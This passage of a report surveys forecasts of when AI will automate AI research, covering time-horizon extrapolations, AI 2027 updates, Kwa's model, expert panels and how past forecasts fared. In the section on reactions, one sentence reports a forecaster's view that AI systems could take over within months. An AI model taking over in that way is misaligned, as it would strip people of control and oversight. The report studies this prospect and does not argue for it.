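| One working month, 50% success | 3.4 | 10, 14 or 24 |
| One working month, 80% success | 5.8 | 17, 23 or 41 |
| One working year, 80% success | 9.4 | 28, 38 or 66 |

Going from the first row to the last adds six doublings, which delays the date by a year and a half at the fastest rate and three and a half years at the slowest.

The starting value also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. AI systems passed the one-month level on these tasks some time ago. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the same post estimates a horizon of a half or a third of METR's figure, which would delay the one-month level by 3 to 11 months. Naam's comparison with the companies'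 own figures found a much larger gap, about 33-fold for OpenAI at 80% success, which would add five doublings, or 15 to 35 months.

If AI systems reached a one-month horizon on schedule, this would show only that the trend had continued, whereas an intelligence explosion would be a sharp departure from it. The systems might also still need people to choose their projects, or have too little compute to test their ideas.

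A large acceleration could also come before models reach that level. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* contained a guess that models would need horizons of about six months to make research at AI companies twice as fast. By November, the best models could do tasks that take people about a working week, and METR thought Anthropic's models were already improving at about twice the old pace, mostly because of AI.

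### What the main forecasts assume

The best-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that describes month by month how AI might go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race ahead. The story assumes that AI speeds up research considerably before automating all of it, and that the acceleration then continues.

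The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their median dates were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, can still think it will more likely than not arrive after 2027. Many readers mistook 2027 for the date by which the team thought superhuman AI would probably exist.

The team, now called the AI Futures Project, has since revised its forecasts several times. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than the team had previously estimated, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point.

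By April, the forecasts were getting shorter again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of METR's new tasks and newer models. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

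In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly but added methods based on coding uplift and company revenue. They acknowledged that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

Their model has 33 parameters. One of them, which describes whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa built a simpler model with eight parameters, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its main equation resembles the one for r:

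growth rate of software efficiency = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

Here L is the number of human researchers, f the share of research tasks that AI has automated, C the lab's compute and S the efficiency of its software. The exponents α and ζ describe how much research responds to labour and compute, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. As under Amdahl's law, automating 99% of the tasks lets people work 100 times as fast on the rest. But Kwa's values for α average about 0.2, so software progress becomes only about 2.5 times as fast, with everything else equal.

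The automated share f rises with the lab's "effective compute", which is C multiplied by S. Kwa assumes that AI had automated 25–50% of tasks in January 2026. He thinks getting from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Because the ranges for his inputs are so wide, he ran the model many times and got a median date of about 2032 for 99% automation.

In most runs of the model, software in 2035 is between a thousand and ten million times as efficient as in 2026. Kwa starts from a pace of fivefold a year, which would multiply efficiency by about two million if it held for those nine years. In much of his range, then, software improves more slowly on average than it did at the start, even though AI does nearly all the work. A lab could therefore automate its research almost completely without self-sustaining acceleration.

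Kwa chose cautious assumptions. In his model, AI never automates every task, and the tasks it can do never make up for those it can't. The model also leaves out superhuman research taste, which he says could make takeoff faster. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That conclusion is too strong for a model he built in about 15 hours, with inputs he calls "basically educated guesses".

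Chan and colleagues make a more limited forecast and treat whether an explosion would follow as a further question. They cite "tentative extrapolations" in which, by mid-2028, AI will automate AI research projects that last months. If such a project takes three months, or about 500 hours, the 50% horizon has to double about five times from 16 hours. Reaching that level by mid-2028 requires a doubling time of a little over five months, which is slower than the recent pace.

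Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark relies more on judgement. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement "happens by the end of 2028". The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he also gave 30% for 2027 and bases his case mainly on benchmark trends.

Clark's definition requires only a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", even if people would still make the work faster or better. In October, he made a broader claim about AI reaching the frontier of science, writing that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). He gave no probability or date that anyone could check.

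### Which forecasts changed after November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to expect faster progress, and the AI Futures Project made one of the largest changes. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning a system so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone substantially slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

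They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in uplift from each index point | July or December 2027 |
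| Keep only runs of their own model that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

The methods behind these dates are not independent, so the agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it appears. Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, and several depend on METR's estimate of the acceleration.

The last method simulates many possible futures and keeps only those in which AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The forecast is the median date in the remaining futures. But in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large, so the forecast comes from a small group of unusually fast simulated futures. A model that gives such a low probability to something that happens may be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't settle on an explanation. They also found that the dates get later if they require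 a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

Cotra calculated that a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, and METR's single year of faster progress is not yet enough evidence to establish that.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions. Christiano, who had long predicted a slow takeoff, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people were correcting an earlier mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid progress for months.

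Kwa's model, Clark's 60% estimate and Chan and colleagues' mid-2028 forecast all predate METR's assessment, which is hardest to reconcile with Kwa's model. Cotra estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. In Kwa's model, that would correspond to at least 90% automation, a level the model doesn't reach until about 2029 with middling parameter values. Either Anthropic is far ahead of the model's timeline, or the tenfold estimate is too high.

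### What researchers and forecasting panels expect

Few people publish forecasts of takeoff, and many of them know one another. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a somewhat broader group of 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier labs, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

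Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to become very good at coding first and then at research, but disagreed about what would happen afterwards and when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs were.

It isn't obvious which group to trust more. Lab researchers can see unreleased models and know how their own work is changing. But people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join a lab, and lab researchers benefit if others believe in it.

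The researchers also disagreed about whether labs would release models that greatly speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep the models for themselves, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. Those who expected secrecy mentioned competition and scarce compute. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Those who expected release pointed out that labs need revenue to satisfy their investors. The researchers were split on whether governments should set "red lines" for AI research, but almost all favoured more transparency.

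These numbers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part. They found many participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, or through recommendations from other participants. The interviews also predate most of the progress of 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives much later dates for a broader milestone. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by the end of the century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Superforecasters gave the milestone about an 80% chance of happening this century, so their answers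 imply about a 40% chance by 2047.

Much of the gap between these dates and the others comes from asking about different events.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could plausibly build its successor alone | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI automates research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 |
| METR, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research tasks | About 2032 |
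| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if this century |

AI research is one digital field in which results are often easy to check. The panel's milestone also requires AI to be better than most lawyers, teachers and managers, and slow progress in a single occupation is enough to delay it. Someone could consistently expect automated AI research in 2028 and the broader milestone in 2050 if they thought an intelligence explosion would not happen or would improve some abilities more slowly than others.

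But the different questions explain only part of the difference between the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and the panel was asked about a similar milestone. The panel answered before METR's assessment, which may account for some of the remaining difference. Most of the rest probably comes from the fourth step of a forecast, because the AI Futures Project expects automated research to produce the remaining abilities within a year or so.

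The panel also expected slower progress on a precisely defined measure, the 80% time horizon. Its median expert predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Together, these forecasts imply a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years or more, compared with a few months in the recent data. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which is also well behind the trend.

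Better surveys could separate these disagreements. In a small pilot, METR (2025) and the institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, in several hypothetical cases. Such questions let people who disagree about when AI will reach a given ability find out whether they agree about its consequences.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

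Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd compared predictions with about 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances that these leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

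The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, for the end of 2026, but the best score was 94% by September.

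These errors are not all independent evidence that forecasters are too cautious. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a number about halfway between the old trend and the new one, so the same mistake made several of his forecasts too low. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, so underestimating benchmark results did not necessarily mean underestimating AI's wider effects.

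In February 2026, the AI 2027 team graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). It found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate it later raised to about 75%. At 65%, an event the scenario places 21 months after publication would take 32 months, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of during 2027.

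Individual measures varied widely around this average. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion was slightly ahead of the prediction, while the best score on a version of SWE-bench in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift, which is much closer to the cause of an intelligence explosion, was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. It attributed the 65% mainly to measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction.

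By November, uplift appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario instead of behind it. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Uplift may have risen that quickly, but both figures are rough because the February grade depended on the team's own estimates of uplift and METR's range for the overall pace was wide.

That range also affects how to judge forecasts of less acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's estimate of at least 1.5, made about six weeks before the assessment, was closer to METR's eventual figure. Greenblatt's estimate was probably too low, but METR said it would not be surprised by an overall pace 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused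 80% of that increase, its contribution would be a factor of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range.

Some predictions of a slowdown have also done badly so far. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that doubling times would return towards seven months in 2026 or 2027, once labs could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. In METR's newest figures, the doubling time is still under four months, though Kinniment and colleagues warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

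Other forecasts have not yet been settled. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt thought it unlikely that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Starting from three-hour tasks in April 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks in March 2028, shortly after that cutoff, if task length doubled every four months, and in September 2027 if it doubled every three.

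Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", its term for systems that match or exceed top human experts across many fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction. It called for a more precise definition of the prediction and for intermediate predictions, so that people could tell before the deadline whether it was on track.
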